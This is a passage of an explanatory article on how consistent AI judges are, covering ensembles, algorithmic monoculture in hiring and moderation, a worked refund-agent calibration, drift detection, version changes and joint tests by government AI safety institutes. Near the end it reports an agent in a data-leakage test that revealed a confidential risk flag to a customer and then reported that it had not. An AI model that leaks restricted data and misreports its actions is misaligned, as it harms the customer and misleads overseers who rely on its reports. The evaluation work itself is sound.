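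The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets, though the usual loss is presumably smaller.

The early version's test on online comments is more revealing, because it shows that an unverified assumption about what people meant can reverse the ranking of judges. The dataset combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" in one answer, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". If none would, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same decision as people on 61% of comments, and Mistral Small did on 6%. If 40% would, Claude matched people on 42% of comments, and Mistral Small matched them on all of them. Mistral Small may not be a good judge under either assumption,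 since a judge that called every comment toxic would produce the same pattern.

Another approach is to compare the distribution of verdicts with the distribution of human opinion, as Li, Yu and Li did for their panel of 32 judges. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is a common measure of the mismatch between two distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, but otherwise it can depend on which one is used as $p$. If people split 60 to 40 and a judge is certain that the comment is toxic, the divergence is 0.51 with the judge's distribution as $p$. With the people's distribution as $p$, it is infinite, because the judge gave no probability to an answer that 40% of people chose. In the toxicity test, Claude was selected using one direction and Mistral Small using the other, so a team that uses this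 measure has to decide how heavily to penalise overconfidence.

The comment still has to either stay up or come down. A judge that answered "toxic" at random 60% of the time would match the distribution of people's answers perfectly, but it would treat two identical comments differently 48% of the time. It is better to use the distribution only as a measurement and apply one fixed cut-off to it, as in the platform's rule about half of people. Everyone then faces the same rule, and the rule still takes people's differences into account. Guerdan and colleagues regard the cut-off as a policy decision.

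This works only if the measurement is good. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on one person's label differed from decisions based on the whole population in 30% of cases. Adding a "maybe" option seems to reduce the number of labels needed, since one label per case with it was as useful for choosing a judge as three without it.

### The value of a second opinion

Making judges alike can also remove the benefit of averaging their scores. *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) shows that the squared error of a panel's average score equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their scores. Suppose judge A always scores essays 10 points too high and judge B always scores them 10 points too low. Their average squared error is 100 and the variance is also 100, so the average of their scores is exactly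 right. If a team adjusts B to match A, the variance falls to zero and the average is 10 points too high.

Whether this matters depends on how the team uses the judges:

| | Typical error if each essay goes to one judge | Typical error if both judges score every essay and the team averages |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 10 | 0 |
| B adjusted to match A | 10 | 10 |
| Both adjusted to an outside reference, leaving independent errors of about 4 points | 4 | 2.8 |

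When the judges divide the essays between them, matching B to A helps somewhat. The typical error is still 10 points, but a student's score no longer shifts by 20 points depending on who marks the essay. When the judges score every essay together, the same adjustment makes an accurate panel inaccurate. Matching each judge to an outside reference, such as a set of anchor cases, helps when the essays are divided. When the judges score together, it slightly reduces accuracy in this example, but only because A's and B's errors happened to cancel exactly, which a team without reference labels couldn't have known.

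Krogh and Vedelsby wrote of neural networks, "We want the networks to disagree!", but only if the individual errors do not grow. If A is 30 points too high and B is 10 points too low, the spread is 400, four times what it was before, but the judges' average squared error is 500 and the panel's average is still off by 10 points. Adding an eccentric judge just to increase disagreement is therefore a bad idea.

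Creating useful disagreement on purpose can also be hard. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks on 200 examples and withheld a different 40 from each to make the networks differ. The panel's error was no lower than when they withheld nothing. In other experiments, withholding examples sometimes lowered the error and sometimes did not.

Disagreement can also help a team find cases for human review, because the team can calculate the spread of the judges' scores without knowing the right scores. The spread can't exceed the judges' average squared error, because the panel's squared error can't be negative. A case with a large spread must therefore have large errors, but a case with a small spread may have them too. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to decide which examples to label next. Their networks learned faster when each new example was the one they differed on most, out of 800 candidates,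 than when it was chosen at random. A team that has adjusted its judges to copy one another loses this way of finding errors.

When AI judges share so many mistakes that they have little useful disagreement, a team has reason to look for independence elsewhere. Kohli's nine judges, for example, were worth only about two independent ones. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends adding human review, rule-based checks and judges with different training, and accepts that this diversity may make each agent less consistent. A team can probably limit that inconsistency by giving every judge the same definition of a pass but different ways to check it. One judge might compare the citations with their sources while another looks for gaps in the argument.

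### One standard used everywhere

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can make decisions worse overall, even if the shared algorithm is better than what each decision-maker used before. In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or a common algorithm, then hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

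If two firms hire in turn using the same algorithm, the second gets the next candidate on a list that may be wrong. If the second firm uses its own evaluator instead, it gets an independent ranking of the remaining candidates. Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to a firm. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. Yet if both use it, the two people they hire are worth 4.47 in total on average, slightly less than the 4.48 they would be worth if both firms had kept their own evaluators.

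Most critics of monoculture worry more about the applicants. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term *outcome homogenisation* for the tendency of the same people to fail with every decision-maker. They measure it by comparing how often this happens with how often it would happen if the $k$ decisions were independent:

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ reject})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k} \Pr(\text{decision-maker } i \text{ rejects})}.$$

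If three employers each reject half of their applicants independently, we would expect 12.5% of people to be rejected by all three. If 25% are, then $H$, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate, is 2. In the 2022 experiments, systems that shared training data consistently had a higher $H$. Systems built on the same general-purpose model did not always have a higher $H$; it depended on how developers had adapted the model.

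Employers who use different language models can still exclude the same people. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview if the firms ranked at random, but about 20% got none when each firm used a randomly chosen language model.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested how ten open models chose between pairs of invented applicants before and after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The rate at which all the models excluded an applicant rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of the extra agreement may be reasonable, because the post-trained models' choices depended more on skills and qualifications. But these models were also 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and the exclusion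 rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 3.4 million real job applicants to 156 employers. A company called pymetrics screened them all with algorithms that score online games, not with language models. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% failed the screening for all four. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have failed all four. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed every time.

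None of these people seems to have been shut out of every job. When pymetrics ran a random sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. However, in a simulation where people applied for a wider but realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

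Bommasani and colleagues contrast these results with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce. This contrast is weaker evidence against shared algorithms than it seems, because Kline and colleagues deliberately made the applicants about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ more, and human recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same weak ones.

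#### Does a shared standard exclude more people?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that sharing an algorithm among firms usually doesn't leave more people without jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whatever algorithms the firms use, though sharing an algorithm changes which ten. An applicant whom one firm turns down may be the next firm's first choice, because the first firm has already hired the person above them on the shared list.

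A shared model can even help some applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated a market with a fixed number of jobs. People who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers. Sending 30 applications instead of one made people about twice as likely to find a job when firms shared a model, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked at random. A shared model therefore gave less of an advantage to people with time to send many applications.

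Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. In their simulations, firms hired better people with separate estimates of each candidate than with one shared estimate, but they did best when they shared an algorithm that averaged the separate estimates. The amount of independent information behind a standard therefore seems to matter more than whether firms share that standard. Hedden and Raghavan also worry that if a shared system underrates a good option early on, nobody will try that option again and discover the mistake. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

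But the argument about numbers depends on judges awarding something scarce, and many AI judges don't. A platform can leave up as many comments as it likes, and any number of chatbots can comply with a rule. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if everyone above a fixed score succeeds, people are more likely to succeed somewhere when the algorithms differ.

Suppose five platforms each wrongly remove 10% of harmless posts. If their mistakes are independent, one harmless post in 100,000 is removed by all five, compared with one in ten if they use the same judge. The total number of wrong removals is the same, but the shared judge concentrates them on the same posts, and probably on the same people.

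Separate judges let more dangerous posts through. If each of five platforms independently misses 10% of them, 41% will appear on at least one platform, compared with 10% under a shared judge. A shared standard is therefore safer than separate ones when a single wrong approval does the damage, but riskier when the main harm is being rejected by every platform.

#### Inside one institution and across many

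None of this justifies inconsistency within one institution. Two students who sit the same exam can fairly expect the same standard, and the one who gets the stricter marker usually can't ask for another. Separate institutions can have different aims, so one newspaper may allow harsher comments than another, and a reader who dislikes one policy can go elsewhere. A newspaper therefore has good reason to make its own judges consistent, but no similar reason to match its competitors' standards.

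What counts as one institution depends on who sets the rule. Two benefits offices that apply the same law should reach the same decisions, even if they are in different towns and use different models.

An organisation can also add to uniformity without noticing if it buys its judge from the same supplier as its competitors. Its own decisions may be perfectly consistent while the same people fail everywhere. At pymetrics, 42 models screened applicants for more than one employer. A single employer can't calculate $H$ from its own records, so a supplier, regulator or researcher with data from several employers has to do it.

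### Sorting disagreements by cause

A team that finds its judges disagreeing needs to know why before it tries to make them agree. Apart from plain mistakes, most disagreements have one of four causes:

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A judge changes its verdict when it sees the same case again | Run each judge several times and combine the results |
| Differing strictness | One judge scores lower on nearly every case, but the judges rank the cases similarly | Correct the scores with anchor cases |
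| Ambiguous rule | The judges describe the case in the same way but reach opposite verdicts, and agree once someone spells out the rule | Have the rule's author clarify it |
| Reasonable difference of values | The judges agree on the facts and on what the rule means, and informed people are divided too | Have someone accountable choose, and apply the choice to everyone |

It makes sense to check for the causes in this order, because the first two checks need little human time. Suppose two judges score 200 replies and reach different pass/fail verdicts on 60 of them. Combining several runs might reduce the disputes to 45, and correcting for strictness might reduce them to 30. A person could read those 30 replies in an afternoon and might find that one judge overlooked something in eight, that a clearer rule settles another 15, and that the last seven need a decision about values.

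*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two ways a task can be unclear. A task is *ambiguous* if it lacks the context needed to tell what someone meant, and *vague* if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". These problems need different remedies. If a judge can't tell whether two people are friends joking with each other, the rest of their conversation might help, but a better definition of "insult" won't.

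The dispute over retelling a Holocaust survivor's story in Gen-Z slang is closer to a difference of values, because it depends on which of two reasonably clear passages of the Model Spec takes priority. OpenAI can decide for its own models whether respect for the story or the user's freedom to transform it matters more, and another company could reasonably decide the opposite.

AI judges may split on a case because of quirks of training, even though people might agree on it, so a split alone doesn't show that the case involves a reasonable difference of values. A team can check by asking informed people to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. If most of them mark both "pass" and "fail", either verdict is acceptable, and the institution only needs to pick one and keep to it. If half mark only "pass" and the other half only "fail", people really do disagree, and whoever makes the choice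 should be ready to defend it. If people had to choose a single verdict, both situations could produce the same fifty-fifty split.

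## How is a calibration exercise run, and what happens when a judge is replaced?

Suppose an online shop has three AI agents, A, B and C, built on different models. Each refund request goes to one of them at random, and that agent approves or refuses it under the shop's written policy. The shop wants to know how often a customer's result depends on which agent handles the request, and to make this happen less often. The shop and its figures are invented.

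### The limit and the number of cases

The shop first decides how much disagreement it can accept, because a limit chosen after seeing the results tends to fit them. It allows any pair of agents to disagree on at most 6% of requests. If every pair reached that limit, the three agents would split on 9% of requests, since each split makes two disagreeing pairs. With 10,000 requests a month, 900 customers would get a result that depends on which agent handled their request. Agents can agree and still be wrong, so the shop also limits each agent's errors to 6% of requests.

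The next decision is how many cases to test. For an expected agreement rate $p$ and a margin of $w$ either way, a 95% confidence interval needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

cases. The shop expects agreement of about 90% and wants to know it to within three percentage points, so it needs $3.84 \times 0.09 / 0.0009$, or about 384 cases. A margin of five points would take 138 cases, and a margin of two points 864. The intervals in a study of AI judges by Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, are about as wide as the formula predicts. An accuracy of 68% on 200 cases has a margin of about 6.5 points, and one of 74% on 1,997 cases has a margin of 2.

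The shop draws 400 ordinary requests at random from the previous month. It adds 100 borderline ones that staff pick from appeals and complaints, such as returns that arrived a day late. The borderline requests help the shop find unclear parts of the policy, but it leaves them out of the overall rates because they were chosen for being difficult.

### Reference labels

Three experienced employees label all 500 requests separately, without seeing the agents' verdicts. They can mark "approve", "refuse" or both. They agree on 376 of the ordinary requests and 61 of the borderline ones. The manager who wrote the policy decides the other 63 and records a reason for each.

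That makes 1,500 labels, or about 50 hours of work at two minutes each. A larger project may have to limit the labelling. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of chatbot safety in South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 replies, a 5% sample balanced across languages, models and types of harm. Only some of the replies went to more than one annotator, and a senior reviewer set the final labels. This takes much less work, but disagreement can be measured only on the replies that several annotators labelled.

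### Running the agents

Each agent judges every request three times, which produces 4,500 verdicts. Every verdict starts from a fresh context, so one request can't influence the next. The shop shuffles the requests before each run so that if a provider changes something halfway through, the effect won't fall on just one type of request.

The program that reads the 4,500 outputs finds no clear verdict in 36 of them. The shop retries each of these once. Four remain unreadable, all on borderline requests, and the shop records them as "no decision". In normal service, a person would handle those. The agents approve about 80% of requests, so if unreadable outputs counted as approvals, an agent that produced nothing readable would appear to agree with the others about 80% of the time. Dropping the unreadable cases is safer but can leave each agent with a different and perhaps easier set of requests.

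The shop also has to choose between one call for the whole policy and a separate call for each of its five conditions, which would raise the number of calls to 22,500. Separate calls prevent an agent's answer on one condition from affecting its answer on another, but an agent that sees only the deadline might miss an exception under faulty goods. The shop uses a single call and requires a yes or no on each condition before the verdict, which also shows where two agents disagree. It has to use the same format in service, because MiniMax M2.5's severity on the hate-speech survey changed a lot when it was asked the questions one at a time.

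### What the shop finds

A customer gets only one verdict, so the shop compares the agents' first runs and uses the repeats to estimate noise. The results for the 400 ordinary requests are:

| Pair | Disagreements | Rate | 95% interval | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 24 | 6.0% | 4.1% to 8.8% | 1.5% |
| A and C | 54 | 13.5% | 10.5% to 17.2% | 1.8% |
| B and C | 54 | 13.5% | 10.5% to 17.2% | 1.8% |

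C is clearly over the limit with both A and B. A and B are exactly at the limit with each other, but the interval reaches 8.8%, so the shop can't conclude that they meet it. Because most requests deserve approval, the shop also calculates kappa, which is 0.81 for A and B and 0.63 for each of the other two pairs.

The agents split on 66 of the 400 requests (16.5%) and on 41 of a separate set of 100 borderline requests. Pooling the two sets would give 21.4%, which would not be the rate of disagreement in any real month.

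Compared with the reference labels, A is wrong on 28 requests, B on 30 and C on 54. These totals include 12 requests on which all three agents give the same wrong answer. In nine of the 12, the customer had already received a refund for the same item under another order number, and none of the agents looked it up.

### Causes, remedies and a retest

C approves 72.5% of requests and the other two approve 80%, so C looks like a stricter judge. An employee reads the 66 split cases and finds a different explanation for most of them:

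| Cause | Cases | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "Within 30 days" doesn't say from when, and C counts from the order while A and B count from delivery | 28 | The manager adds "of delivery" |
| "Unused" doesn't say whether trying an item counts as use | 14 | The manager adds a definition and three examples |
| An agent's verdict changes when it runs again | 10 | None, since the noise is small |
| An agent overlooks a fact | 9 | Agents list the key facts before deciding |
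| The customer asks for an exception because of hardship, and staff are divided too | 5 | A person decides |

If the shop had simply told C to be more lenient, C might have reached an 80% approval rate by approving the wrong requests. The staff had always counted from delivery, but nobody had written this down. The shop also gives all three agents access to customers' earlier refunds.

After these changes, the agents split on 9 of the original 400 requests. That figure understates how often they disagree, because the manager wrote the clarifications with those requests in view. The fair test uses 400 new requests from a later month, with new labels. The agents split on 18 of these, or 4.5%. The pairs disagree on 2.5%, 3.0% and 3.5% of requests, and the highest interval ends at 5.8%. Each agent is wrong on about 3%, with intervals that end at 5.5% or lower, so all the agents are within both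 limits. If they had failed, the shop would have needed another 400 new requests for the next attempt.

### Does the score scale matter?

A refund is a yes-or-no decision, but many judges give scores, which requires choosing a scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

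This is a mild reason to prefer 0–5. With 150 items, the 95% interval around 0.853 runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.89, so the lead over 0–100 could easily be due to chance. The best scale also varied with the task: 0–10 for answers from MT-Bench and 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences are. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study doesn't show whether six whole-number scores work better than 101.

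Scores from different scales aren't interchangeable. Li and colleagues converted Mistral 7B's MT-Bench scores from three scales to a common range, and agreement between the scales was still only 0.479. All the judges in an exercise should therefore use the same scale, and a team that changes it can't compare new scores with old ones.

The study also shows why agreement should be reported separately for each task. The reliability of the six models' average score was 0.944 over all 150 items but only 0.573 on the summaries. The pooled figure is higher because very different items are easier to sort into good and bad. The human panel reached 0.930 on the summaries, partly because it had twelve members, but six people would still have reached about 0.87.

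### Watching for changes

A good retest result applies only to the agents and requests as they were at the time, and both can change. Suppose the approval rate falls from 80% to 74% in a month. Customers may be sending weaker requests, or a provider may have changed one of the models without announcing it.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations with anchor cases, which the judge rescores repeatedly, mixed in with its normal work. The anchors and their labels never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the labels and the judge's scores must come from the judge.

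Running a significance test on that gap after every new score causes many false alarms, because each test is another chance of one. In Li's simulations, it raised an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. A program starts with one unit of imaginary money, repeatedly bets that the judge has shifted, and raises an alarm if its money grows 100-fold. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%, even if the program checks after every score. Five criteria and two possible directions require ten such series of bets, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%. The actual rate was 3%.

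Replacing a judge was easier to detect with more anchors and more frequent anchor scoring. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, average scores changed by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five normal cases, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 normal cases, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each.

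Anchor scores don't show whether the incoming cases have changed. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that a judge's agreement with people can fall even when the judge stays the same, because it receives new kinds of cases. If the shop starts selling downloads, its agents may handle requests about them badly while their anchor scores remain perfect. So it makes sense for staff to also label a fresh random sample every month and add new kinds of request to the anchors.

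### When a new model replaces the judge

Sometimes a team deliberately replaces a judge with a newer model, assuming it will judge better. Yang and colleagues tested that assumption on two upgrade paths. One went through four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other through four successive releases from the company MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. The judges compared pairs of answers from three datasets and graded single answers from a fourth.

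The choice of judge made a large difference. On LLMBar, a deliberately tricky set of 419 pairs, accuracy ranged from 46% for the smallest Qwen3 to 90% for GLM-5.1, which served as an outside reference. But no judge was best on every dataset, and on PandaLM, another set of pairs, the largest Qwen3 scored 77% and the smallest 78%.

Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring versions using McNemar's test, which takes only the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, and checks whether one version wins more of them than chance would explain. After correction for running 18 tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a reliable gain, and only on two of the three sets of pairs. None of the MiniMax releases was reliably better than the one before, and neighbouring releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

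This means a team can't assume that a newer release is better without checking. The newer releases may still have been better, since the test can miss small improvements. If two versions differ in correctness on 10% of LLMBar's cases, it will often miss a real improvement of less than about four points.

Better judges were also less biased, but not free of bias. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts on LLMBar and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax judges'. Adding harmless padding to an answer changed 55% and about 13%, respectively.

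#### Juries and debates

Yang and colleagues then tried to improve single judges by running each one several times and taking a majority vote. The smallest Qwen3 was right on 46.3% of LLMBar cases with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. It made mostly the same errors in each run. For the Qwen3 judges, the correlation between repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes gave about as much information as one. For MiniMax it was about 0.7, which makes five votes equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Juries of different models also did worse than independent voters would have.

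A model that allowed for this correlation predicted the juries' accuracy well. It draws each case's chance of a correct vote from a beta distribution with parameters $ps$ and $(1-p)s$, where $p$ is the judge's accuracy, $\rho$ is the correlation and $s = 1/\rho - 1$. When $\rho$ is near 1, the judge is almost always right on some cases and almost always wrong on the rest, so voting can't help. The model's typical prediction error on LLMBar was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for a model that assumed independent votes.

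Debates seemed to work much better, but some of the improvement could come from how the program handled answers it couldn't read. When the smallest Qwen3 debated with GLM-5.1 for up to three rounds, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final decision. The program counted an unreadable answer in the first round as a vote for answer A, and in later rounds it kept the previous vote. A weak model could therefore appear to improve just by giving readable answers in later rounds. Because the program didn't save the raw answers or record which ones it failed to read, Yang and colleagues rightly decline to treat the result as evidence that debate helps. Even if the effect is real, the weaker judge may have adopted the stronger one's verdicts, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 ended its debates with GLM-5.1 at 89.7% accuracy and GLM-5.1 alone had scored 90.0%.

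They recommend that every study of AI judges report the following:

| Risk | What to report |
|---|---|
| Results that cover different cases | The number of valid cases, the number with readable verdicts, and the treatment of ties |
| Unreadable outputs | How often the program could read a verdict, and what it did when it couldn't |
| Bias towards position or length | Results with the answers swapped and with padding added |
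| Correlated votes | The correlation between votes as well as the number of votes |
| Debate effects that nobody can explain | Raw outputs, whether the program could read them, and the verdict after each round |
| Overstated differences | Tests on the same cases, correction for multiple tests, and uncertainty intervals |

For an exercise on consistency, it would be natural to add the exact model version, the full prompt and the dates of the runs.

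### A policy for new versions

Two versions of a judge can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. Suppose the shop considers a new version of agent B and runs it on 200 anchor requests. The old and new versions disagree on 14. By the labels, the old version is right on nine of these and the new one on five, and chance could easily produce that difference ($p = 0.42$). But in 12 of the 14, the new version approves a request that the old one refused, which is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.01$). The new version is more lenient, and a test of accuracy alone would not have detected this.

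What the shop should do depends on the kind of change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three kinds, using judges that scored research proposals in machine learning:

- **The general level moves.** Qwen 3.6 scored higher than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. A team can correct for this with anchor cases.
- **The order changes.** Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No single correction fixes that, so a team has to score the old cases again or keep the old judge.
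- **The scores stop distinguishing between cases.** Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed from one proposal to the next. A team shouldn't use such a judge for that task.

One proposed audit uses about 200 calls to test a new judge before it scores anything important. The team withholds the judge if more than half of its scores are identical or if it barely separates good cases from flawed ones. The team rescores if the old and new versions' rankings of the cases differ more from each other than either version's rankings differ between two runs. If neither problem appears but more than 10% of cases cross the cut-off, the team corrects the scores.

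The audit is a sensible minimum, but two versions can pass it without being interchangeable. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of the anchor proposals crossed the cut-off, and the rule called for a correction. On a larger set, 33% crossed it, and the correction reduced this only to 19%. Even the two Qwen versions' rankings of the larger set differed more from each other than repeated runs of either version did.

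The shop could reasonably stay on one exact version of each model and refuse automatic updates where the provider allows it. Before switching to a replacement, it would test the new model on the anchors and on recent requests, and it would record the date of the switch. To compare this year's refusals with last year's, it should have one version judge a sample from both years.

### Joint tests by government institutes

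Organisations in several countries have tried to grade AI systems in a common way. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies since renamed, began with a pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes that pilot. Two larger exercises followed in 2025, and both compared AI judges with human annotators.

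*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which Singapore's institute ran two chatbots in ten languages and supplied an annotation guide. Institutes with speakers of each language and a single AI judge then judged whether the replies were acceptable. The AI judge and the annotators differed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common disagreement, the AI judge accepted a reply because it opened with a warning, even though it went on to give harmful information. Partway through, the institutes added a "not applicable" category because the existing ones didn't cover every reply.

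The next exercise used two AI judges and agents with tools such as email and file access. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that one judge differed from the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The averages were about 23% and 28%, according to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the annotators. Each agent had 156 tasks per language, so a rate of 23% for one agent in one language has a margin of error of almost seven percentage points.

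Some of this disagreement was avoidable. The judges had to decide whether each task was malicious before grading the agent, and they sometimes got this wrong, although the organisers already knew the answer. France's institute wrote a simpler prompt that left the question out. The annotators also disagreed about some tasks, for instance over whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before labelling starts. They had learned from the previous round to hide the judges' verdicts from the annotators.

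These exercises provide less evidence about whether the institutes themselves apply the same standard. Different people labelled each language, so a high rate in Telugu could mean that the judge was worse in Telugu or that the Telugu annotators were stricter. However, Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English labels, which is the right kind of test. The shared guide and tools also made the institutes less independent of one another. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that in the ten-language exercise, Kenya labelled the Kiswahili replies but didn't choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test.

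South Korea and Singapore later gave up some of that central control. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two countries' institutes agreed on 12 scenarios, the grading criteria and the judge model, then each built its own test system. The results still differed. On Singapore's six scenarios, one agent completed 58% of runs correctly and safely in Singapore's system and 35% in South Korea's.

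The judge probably wasn't the main cause. People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's system and 95.6% in South Korea's. These rates are much higher than in the earlier exercises, perhaps because the criteria were about specific facts, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software), rather than whether it contained "sensitive information". Agreement in Singapore's system was lower for complete runs, at 91.7%, because one disputed criterion can change a run's result.

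One of the scenarios was a refund request from a customer with an internal risk flag. The agent noted that it mustn't reveal the flag, revealed it to the customer, and then reported that it hadn't. A judge that read only this report would have passed the agent, so judges need to see the messages the agent actually sent. To find out whether two institutes' judges agree, both judges should grade the same saved records, since two separately built systems will produce different behaviour to grade.
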